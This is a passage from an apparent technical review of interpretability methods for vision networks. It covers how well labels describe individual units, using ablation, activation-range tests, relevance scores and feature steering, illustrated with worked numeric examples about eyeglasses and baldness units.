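The matrix C gives partial credit for related classes. Its entries are exp(−d²/2), where d is the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. Identical classes get 1, and classes two steps apart get 0.14. CS₁ is high if the unit's top altered images show the same things as its top photographs. CS₂ is high if the network misclassifies the altered images as those things.

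Suppose there are only two unrelated classes, birds and trucks, and all of a unit's top photographs show birds. Of the unit's top altered images, 10% show birds that the network classifies as trucks, and 90% show trucks that the network classifies as birds. Then CS₁ is 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.11, and CS₂ is 0.9/√(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.99.

Dong and colleagues found this pattern in units that seemed to represent objects. Units whose top photographs concentrated more on related classes tended to have lower CS₁ and higher CS₂. One VGG-16 unit appeared to detect birds' heads in photographs, but its top altered images showed various objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. The unit did not respond to altered images of real birds. The team concluded that such units respond to patterns that help the network predict a class, rather than detecting objects or their parts.

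That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The noise was designed to change the predictions of the same networks the team then studied, and it could hardly do so without changing the units that feed into those predictions, such as a bird detector that contributes to the output "bird". The experiment shows that a visible bird's head is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high activation, but not how often the unit responds incorrectly to unaltered photographs.

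Agreement between the real and optimized images would also miss part of what this unit responds to. Image priors are used partly to keep adversarial noise out of optimized images, so the unit's optimized image might well have shown a bird's head, as its photographs did. That match would have been correct for ordinary pictures but wouldn't have shown that the unit also responds to patterns people can't see. Dong and colleagues proposed training networks on adversarial images to make their units more consistent.

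### Units with several preferences

A label can also be right but incomplete. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studies units that respond to several kinds of image, which it calls facets. For example, CaffeNet's "grocery store" output has to respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront seen from the car park.

Starting the optimization from different random images may not reveal the facets, because earlier researchers had found that it usually led to the same final image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore started from photographs:

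1. They collected the images for a unit. For an output unit, these were the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a hidden unit, they were the 1,000 images or patches that activated it most, out of 50,000.
2. They grouped the images by how the network represented them, usually into ten clusters.
3. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. They ran activation maximization from each of these blurry averages.

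The images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper, several yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. Hidden units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the differences between facets grew, first in rotation and colour and, in later layers, in the number and kind of objects.

A unit that responds to peppers of different colours can be labelled "pepper", but no single label covers the InceptionV1 unit described earlier, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For either unit, the nine top photographs and a single optimized image may all show whichever facet activates it most. If a unit responded strongly to bald heads and slightly less strongly to swimming caps, the photographs and the optimized image would all show bald heads, and a researcher would not find out about the caps.

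Starting from clusters of photographs can reveal a unit's facets, but it produces one image for each cluster, and the researcher chooses the number of clusters whether or not the unit has that many facets. The optimized images also depend on the photographs, which makes a match between them weaker evidence. Much of the starting picture can survive optimization. The network assigned some of the grocery store images higher confidence as custard apples or figs than as a grocery store, although the search was maximizing the grocery store output.

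### What moderate activations reveal

Looking only at a unit's highest activations can hide a correlated attribute altogether. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, demonstrated this with white shapes on a black background. They trained a network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart on images where squares were usually on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In their main example, position predicted the shape for about 60% of the training images.

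The six images that most activated the "square" output were all large squares, with no tendency to be on the left, so they gave no evidence that position mattered. The team then took six random images for which the output was near zero. Three of these showed other shapes on the left, the side the network associated with squares. A large, clear square apparently activates the output strongly wherever it is, so position matters only when the shape is less decisive.

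Six images is a small sample, but the team also tested the idea on CelebA, training a ResNet-50 to recognize blond hair. Blond men made up 1% of the training photographs and blond women 14%, so the network could use gender as a shortcut. Its accuracy was 95.4% on average but only 47.8% on the group it handled worst.

The team selected faces with an output near zero, removed those whose labels looked doubtful, and sorted the rest into three clusters. One contained hair between brown and blond, and another contained unusual pictures, such as badly lit ones. The third contained blond people with features associated with men, such as short hair and a particular jaw shape. The team also looked for such a group by clustering all the faces, but found nothing useful because the common groups hid the rare ones.

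O'Mahony and colleagues then retrained the network's final layer on a balanced selection of these faces. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell to 90.9%. The improvement supports the idea that the network had relied on gender and that this reliance showed in the moderate activations. However, they studied only output units, leaving hidden units to future work, and a person had to recognize the pattern in the clusters.

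For the "baldness" unit, the equivalent check is to look at faces that moderately activate it. If many of them show older people with hair, age is a better explanation than baldness. This check doesn't establish whether moderate activations also affect the model's decisions, which depends on how much of the unit's effect comes from its top images.

### Testing a label on the whole range

Looking at moderate activations can suggest a better label but does not measure how well any label fits. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a test on a unit's top images measures only recall, here the share of those images that contain the concept. It does not measure what share of all images containing the concept activate the unit.

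Suppose a unit responds strongly to 100 of 10,000 faces, and 90 of those 100 have glasses. The label "eyeglasses" then has a recall of 90%. But if 600 of the 10,000 faces have glasses, the unit responds strongly to only 15% of the faces with glasses. It may detect one style of frame rather than glasses in general.

In the crowdsourced study described earlier, later published as *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues used the correlation between activation and concept over a whole dataset:

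ρ = average over all images of [(a(x) − μₐ)/σₐ] × [(c(x) − μ_c)/σ_c]

Here c(x) is 1 if the concept is in the image and 0 otherwise, and μ and σ are means and standard deviations. A label such as "face" gets no credit in CelebA, because c(x) is the same for every image.

The measure can separate the two invented units from the start of this section, whose top photographs could be identical. If every face gives the average activation of its group, the correlations are:

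| Label | Baldness unit | Age unit |
|---|---|---|
| "Bald" | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| "Older" | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Having three people check every image for one concept would cost about $600 for a single unit and label. A small random sample would be cheaper to check, but it may contain no examples of a rare concept. The team therefore used importance sampling. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess where the concept appears, and showed people more of the images expected to contribute most to the correlation. They then gave those images less weight in the calculation to correct for choosing them more often.

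Human mistakes were the other difficulty. In a trial with five units, 300 images per unit and nine raters per image, raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would find about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. A majority vote among three raters would still wrongly mark about 46.

Combining the ratings with Bayes' rule reduced this problem. Suppose the concept has a 1% chance of being in an image before anyone looks. If all three raters say it is there, the probability rises to about 75%. If two say yes and one says no, it is only about 6%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. This method cut the number of ratings needed about fivefold and, together with the choice of images, made the whole evaluation about 150 times cheaper.

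The full study tested labels for 100 random units in each of two networks. Labels from the best automatic method had an average correlation with unit activation between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the network and on how the team combined the ratings. At a correlation of 0.25, a label accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation. Many of these units probably respond to several things, or to something no short label describes.

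A high correlation would still leave some of the original explanations for the "baldness" unit possible. Nearly every bald head in an ordinary photograph has a bright, smooth region above the eyes, so the labels "baldness" and "bright, smooth region above the eyes" would score about the same however many images people checked. Telling them apart would require images such as a bald head in shadow or a person in a pale swimming cap.

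## What interventions show about a unit's role in decisions

Suppose the label "eyeglasses" has passed every test so far, and glasses themselves, not something that accompanies them, raise the unit's activation. Removing the unit might still barely change the face classifier's "young" scores. To find out how much the unit matters, a researcher has to measure or calculate how changing its activation affects the output.

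### From activation to output

The calculation is simplest in the last hidden layer, because the output there is a weighted sum. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is the weight from that unit to the "young" output, and b is a constant, then

output = b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

A change of Δaᵢ in one unit therefore changes the output by wᵢ × Δaᵢ. With invented numbers for the two units in the running example:

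| Unit | Change in activation when its concept appears | Weight | Change in the "young" output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | +5 | 0.02 | +0.1 |
| Baldness | +2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The eyeglasses unit responds more strongly, but the baldness unit has twelve times the effect on the output. If the output starts at 0, a 50% probability of "young", the eyeglasses unit raises the probability to 52% and the baldness unit lowers it to 23%. A researcher might have expected the eyeglasses unit to lower it too, because older people wear glasses more often.

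A high activation does not imply a large influence, because activations have no fixed scale. Multiplying a unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 would leave every prediction unchanged. A large weight doesn't imply a large influence either, since a unit whose activation hardly varies from face to face adds nearly the same amount to every face's score.

Glasses can affect the model's output even if the eyeglasses unit has little effect on it. Suppose 30 other units respond weakly to glasses and together lower the output by 0.9. Adding glasses to a face then changes the output by −0.8 in total, or by −0.9 if the eyeglasses unit is held fixed. The earlier formula for a unit's share of the effect gives the eyeglasses unit 1 − 0.9/0.8, or −12.5%. The model does use glasses as a sign of age, but its best detector of glasses slightly reduces their effect on the output.

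Units in earlier layers don't connect to the output through a single weight, and their effect can depend on the rest of the image. Suppose two units both detect glasses, and a later unit adds up their activations but never outputs more than 5. When both detectors are at 5, ablating either one leaves the later unit at 5, while ablating both drops it to 0. Testing the detectors one at a time would make it seem that neither matters. Later layers may also compensate for an ablated unit. In the language-model experiments that Hu and colleagues cite, the amount of compensation varied from input to input.

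### Selectivity and overall performance

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether units that strongly prefer one class matter more to a network. They studied a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's selectivity with the same kind of index that Bardon and colleagues used for face neurons. The index is the difference between the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and its mean activation on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two. They then set the unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose.

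In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, but nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet-50, ablating selective channels did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for a unit's optimal input by activation maximization, may be misleading.

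They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as glasses. The two can differ widely. Suppose the eyeglasses unit has an activation of 5 on every face with glasses and 0 on every other face, and that 3% of young people and 15% of older people wear glasses. Its mean activations on the two classes are 0.15 and 0.75, which gives a selectivity of 0.67. If glasses were equally common in both groups, its selectivity would be 0, although it would still detect glasses perfectly. The study therefore leaves open whether units that detect concepts well tend to have a large effect on the output, but it does show that high class selectivity is not evidence of such an effect.

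### Damage to particular classes

Averaging accuracy over all classes can hide what a unit does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a unit changed accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, the top photographs for one unit showed beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". A 23-point loss on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by just 0.06 points. Removing a unit whose top photographs showed waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

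For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Choosing the worst-hit of 365 classes inflates such figures somewhat. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit changed the answer on 10 random images in every class, and each change was equally likely to fix an error or cause one, the worst-hit class would lose about 5 points by chance. Chance can't explain losses of 23 or 50 points, or why the damaged classes fit the photographs so well.

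Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units do not matter more to overall accuracy, but found that removing one causes a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affects most. How well a unit matched a visual concept predicted that drop less well than its selectivity did. They attribute this to concept detectors contributing to many classes, as a bed detector does to both bedrooms and hostels.

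Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on the same scenes. For each scene, they used training images to rank the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone hurt performance. They then used other images to measure the effect of removing groups. The middle column shows how well the network told ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

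| Units removed | "Ski resort" against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. Across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene left an average accuracy of 53.0% on it, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

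These results are good evidence that units with sensible labels take part in decisions. However, Bau and colleagues selected units by how much damage removing them did and then looked at their labels, which shows how often important units are labeled. Someone who has labeled a unit "eyeglasses" needs to know how often labeled units are important, and the two rates can be very different. For example, if 15 of the 20 important units and 200 of the other 492 had clear labels, 75% of important units would be labeled, but only 7% of labeled units would be important for that scene.

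The same team intervened on a network that generates images of outdoor scenes with churches. Turning off 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree area from its images. Other objects stayed intact, and parts of buildings appeared where trees had covered them. Activating 20 units associated with doors could add a door in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. These changes are better evidence of what the units do than a drop in accuracy would be, because the expected object changed and the rest of the image mostly did not.

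### What remains without the selective units

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested this by discouraging class selectivity during training. They found that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. A trained network may still depend on its eyeglasses unit, though, even if it could have learned its task without one.

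Hu and colleagues also cite more recent work for the claim that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) searched 35 trained networks for units that responded much more to one category (faces, bodies or scenes) than to any other kind of test image. They then removed these units and used the remaining ones to predict activity in human brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. The predictions were almost as accurate as before the removal, while predictions from the selective units alone were substantially worse.

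This experiment did not measure the networks' own decisions, so it doesn't support the claim Hu and colleagues cite it for. Dipani and Ratan Murty also fitted a new prediction model after removing the units. A new model can use whatever information is left, while ordinary ablation keeps the later weights as they were. Their result is evidence that much of the information the selective units carried about these categories was also available from other units. They also found very different selective units when they used two standard sets of test images, so a label such as "face unit" may depend on the images used to find it.

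In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle tested how removing units affects recognition. They used networks trained without category labels, which had developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing the units for one category mainly impaired recognition of particular kinds of image, and the impairment differed between categories. Removing a whole group avoids one weakness of ablating single units, which is that duplicates in the group can compensate for the missing unit.

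### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images

Even if a unit matters, its top images may have little to do with why. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the effect on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They defined the impact of unit k on image x as

Iₖ(x) = [ΔAccₖ(x) − ΔLₖ(x)] / 2

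Here ΔAccₖ(x) is the difference the unit makes to whether the network classifies x correctly, as a share of all correct answers. ΔLₖ(x) is the difference it makes to the loss on x, as a share of the total loss. A positive impact means the unit helps.

Their measure, Top Impact, is the share of a unit's impact that comes from the images that activate it most:

TIₖ(β) = Σ |Iₖ(x)| over the top fraction β of images / Σ |Iₖ(x)| over all images

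If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β. The averages over all units were:

| Images with the highest activations | Share of all images | Share of the unit's impact | Impact per image, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

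A top image accounts for several times as much of a unit's impact as an average image, but there are too few top images to account for much of the total. The labeling program MILAN uses 15 images per unit, so its label could be right about all of them and still leave more than 99.7% of the unit's impact undescribed. An optimized image does not describe the rest, because it also shows what produces an extreme activation.

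One of the ResNet-50's units activated strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dog-like animals. If its top photographs and an optimized image both showed skiing, a label based on them would leave out what the unit does on pictures of dogs.

These figures are not evidence against a label that also fits moderate activations. If glasses explain a unit's activation across the whole range, "eyeglasses" describes most of the unit's impact, even when the researcher chose the label from only nine photographs.

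Top Impact can also understate the importance of the top images, because it adds up absolute values. Suppose a unit improves the result by 1 on each of its top 100 images, improves it by 0.01 on each of half the other 49,900, and worsens it by 0.01 on each of the rest. All of the net benefit comes from the top 100, but their Top Impact is 100/599, or 17%.

Oikarinen and Weng also propose a way to test how well a label captures a unit's effect on the output. A program predicts the unit's activation on each image from the label alone and puts the prediction in place of the real activation. The label's score is

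α = 1 − Σ |L_label − L| / Σ |L_mean − L|

where L is the ordinary loss on an image, L_label the loss with the predicted activation, and L_mean the loss with the unit fixed at its average. If fixing the unit changes the loss by 0.020 on average and the label's predictions change it by 0.015, the score is 0.25. A perfect label would score 1.

One method describes each unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". These descriptions scored more than three times as high as labels from earlier methods, which fits the finding that many units respond to several things.

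### Raising "glasses" in a gender classifier

Researchers can also raise a feature instead of removing it. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) did this with a "glasses" feature on photographs from the CelebA dataset. They trained a one-layer classifier to predict gender from CLIP's embeddings of the photographs, and it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.99. A sparse autoencoder split each embedding into features, which they named by comparing them with CLIP's embeddings of words. The photographs that most activated "bearded", "blondes" and "glasses" matched those names.

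Zaigrajew and colleagues then raised one feature at a time, converted the result back into an embedding and ran the classifier on it. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and raising "blondes" moved it towards female. Across the dataset, "glasses" had only a modest association with male predictions. The demonstrations used one photograph of a woman and one of a man, so they show the direction of each effect but not its average size.

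The probabilities levelled off as the features rose, and the team treats these plateaus as a guide to the strength of each association. The speed of the change may be a better guide. In a one-layer classifier, raising a feature by δ changes the output by δ(w · d), where w is the list of the classifier's weights and d is the direction the feature adds to the embedding. Suppose w · d is −0.3 for glasses and a woman's photograph starts at an output of 4:

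| Increase in the "glasses" feature | Output | Probability of "female" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | −2 | 12% |
| 40 | −8 | 0.03% |

With w · d at −0.15, the same changes would take increases twice as large, but the probability would end up at the same plateau near zero. (This assumes that the classifier does not first rescale every embedding to the same length.)

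The experiment shows that the classifier's output depends on the "glasses" feature. How much real glasses affect a prediction also depends on how far they raise the feature. If they raise it by 2, they would lower the probability in this example by only one point, although a large enough increase can reverse the prediction. The feature could also carry some information about male faces, since CLIP learned from photographs in which glasses may be more common on men. Adding glasses to photographs of women and running the whole classifier on them would show how much of the effect comes from the glasses.

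### Choosing units and images by their contribution

So far, the label or the activation has mostly determined which units and images to examine. Another approach is to start from the prediction and look for the units that contributed to it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced a measure called conductance, which is the part of a prediction that flows from the input through a given hidden unit. The method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* scores units in a similar way:

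sⱼ = (zⱼ − zⱼ′) × average of ∂F/∂zⱼ between z′ and z

Here z is the list of activations for a photograph, z′ is a baseline of zeros, and F is the score for the predicted class. The average covers 100 equal steps from z′ to z. In the last hidden layer, the derivative ∂F/∂zⱼ is the unit's weight, so an eyeglasses unit with an activation of 5 again gets 5 × 0.02 = 0.1.

In a test on 1,000 photographs, a ResNet-50 assigned the image optimized for the six highest-scoring units to the same class as the original photograph 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11% of the time, but using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's own units raised that figure to 99%.

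For the ResNet-50, strongly activating the six units was therefore usually enough to produce the prediction. The prediction for the photograph may still not have depended on them, since other units might have produced it without them. Ablating the six units while the network processes the photograph would test this.

Contribution can also determine which photographs to look at. Achtibat and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation, which starts from the score for a class and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it. Relevance maximization then ranks photographs by the relevance a unit receives instead of by its activation. As a simplified example, take a unit in a middle layer and two photographs:

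| Photograph | Activation | Effect on "young" per unit of activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Photograph A ranks first by activation and photograph B by contribution. For units in the last hidden layer, the weight is the same for every photograph, so ranking by activation times weight gives the same order as ranking by activation when the weight is positive. In earlier layers, comparing the two rankings is a useful check. If the photographs that activate the unit most show glasses but those with the highest contributions show something else, "eyeglasses" is an incomplete description of what the unit does for that output.

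*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses activation to label units and relevance scores to identify which labeled units contribute to a given class. To label a unit, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part, and averages their embeddings from a model such as CLIP. It then compares this average with the embeddings of possible labels.

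In a ResNet-50, the units relevant to "ox" included some for horns and fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people. To test the influence of the last three, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that showed them without an ox. When only one was present, the "ox" output separated these pictures from real photographs of oxen almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. When all three were present, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five classes for more than half of the pictures. The relevance scores had identified real influences, but the generated pictures were needed to show that each was weak alone.

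The team also examined a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. Units for red skin and band-aids contributed strongly to the answer "other", and units for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The researchers removed 40 of the 512 units in the next-to-last layer because their labels matched irrelevant features. Accuracy on clean images improved, but the network remained highly sensitive to these features. Adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered accuracy on them by over 20%. Retraining the network on images with random artefacts added reduced this sensitivity far more.

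The tint must therefore have affected the network's answer through other units. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because units that detect red skin and support "other" should make the network more likely to answer "other" on a reddened image. A red tint over the whole image may affect this network differently from red skin. Either way, the labels and relevance scores together did not predict the network's response.

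### What an intervention can get wrong

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the activation. Setting a unit to zero can put it outside its normal range, because many units are never at zero on ordinary images, and later layers have adapted to their usual values. On CIFAR-10, however, Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their mean did much more damage than setting them to zero.

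The choice also affects which images appear to matter. Suppose the eyeglasses unit has an activation of 5 on the 6% of faces with glasses and 2 on all others:

| Value that replaces the activation | Share of the total change that falls on faces with glasses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 2.18 (the mean) | 50% |
| 2 (the usual value without glasses) | 100% |

Replacing the activation with 2 has the same effect on the unit as removing the glasses. Replacing it with 0 also removes a constant that carries no information about glasses, so most of the change occurs on faces without glasses. Oikarinen and Weng used zero for Top Impact, so part of the impact they found outside the top images may come from such constants.

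An intervention can also put the network in a state that no image would produce. When Zaigrajew and colleagues raised a "germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 and then 30, the embedding moved further from that of the original photograph with each increase. If a prediction changes under such conditions, it may be because the later layers are processing input unlike any they received in training.

Changing a unit also changes everything it contributes, not just the part its label describes. Ablating the unit that responds to both skiing and dogs might lower accuracy on dogs, but that wouldn't show whether the unit helps the model recognize skiing. For the eyeglasses unit, a researcher should compare how ablation changes the "young" score for the same faces with and without glasses, and repeat the comparison with random units from the same layer. The score is a better measure than accuracy because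 ablation can change it on many faces without changing any of the classifier's answers.

Copying activations between paired photographs reduces several of these problems. The researcher runs the classifier on a face without glasses but gives the eyeglasses unit the activation it has on the same face with glasses. That value comes from a real image, and the change in the output is the effect that adding glasses has through that unit. The network is in a mixed state, however, because the other units still process a face without glasses. To allow for redundancy, the researcher can copy a group of units together. In the running example, copying the eyeglasses unit alone would raise the "young" output by 0.1, while copying it along with the 30 units that respond weakly to glasses would lower the output by 0.8.
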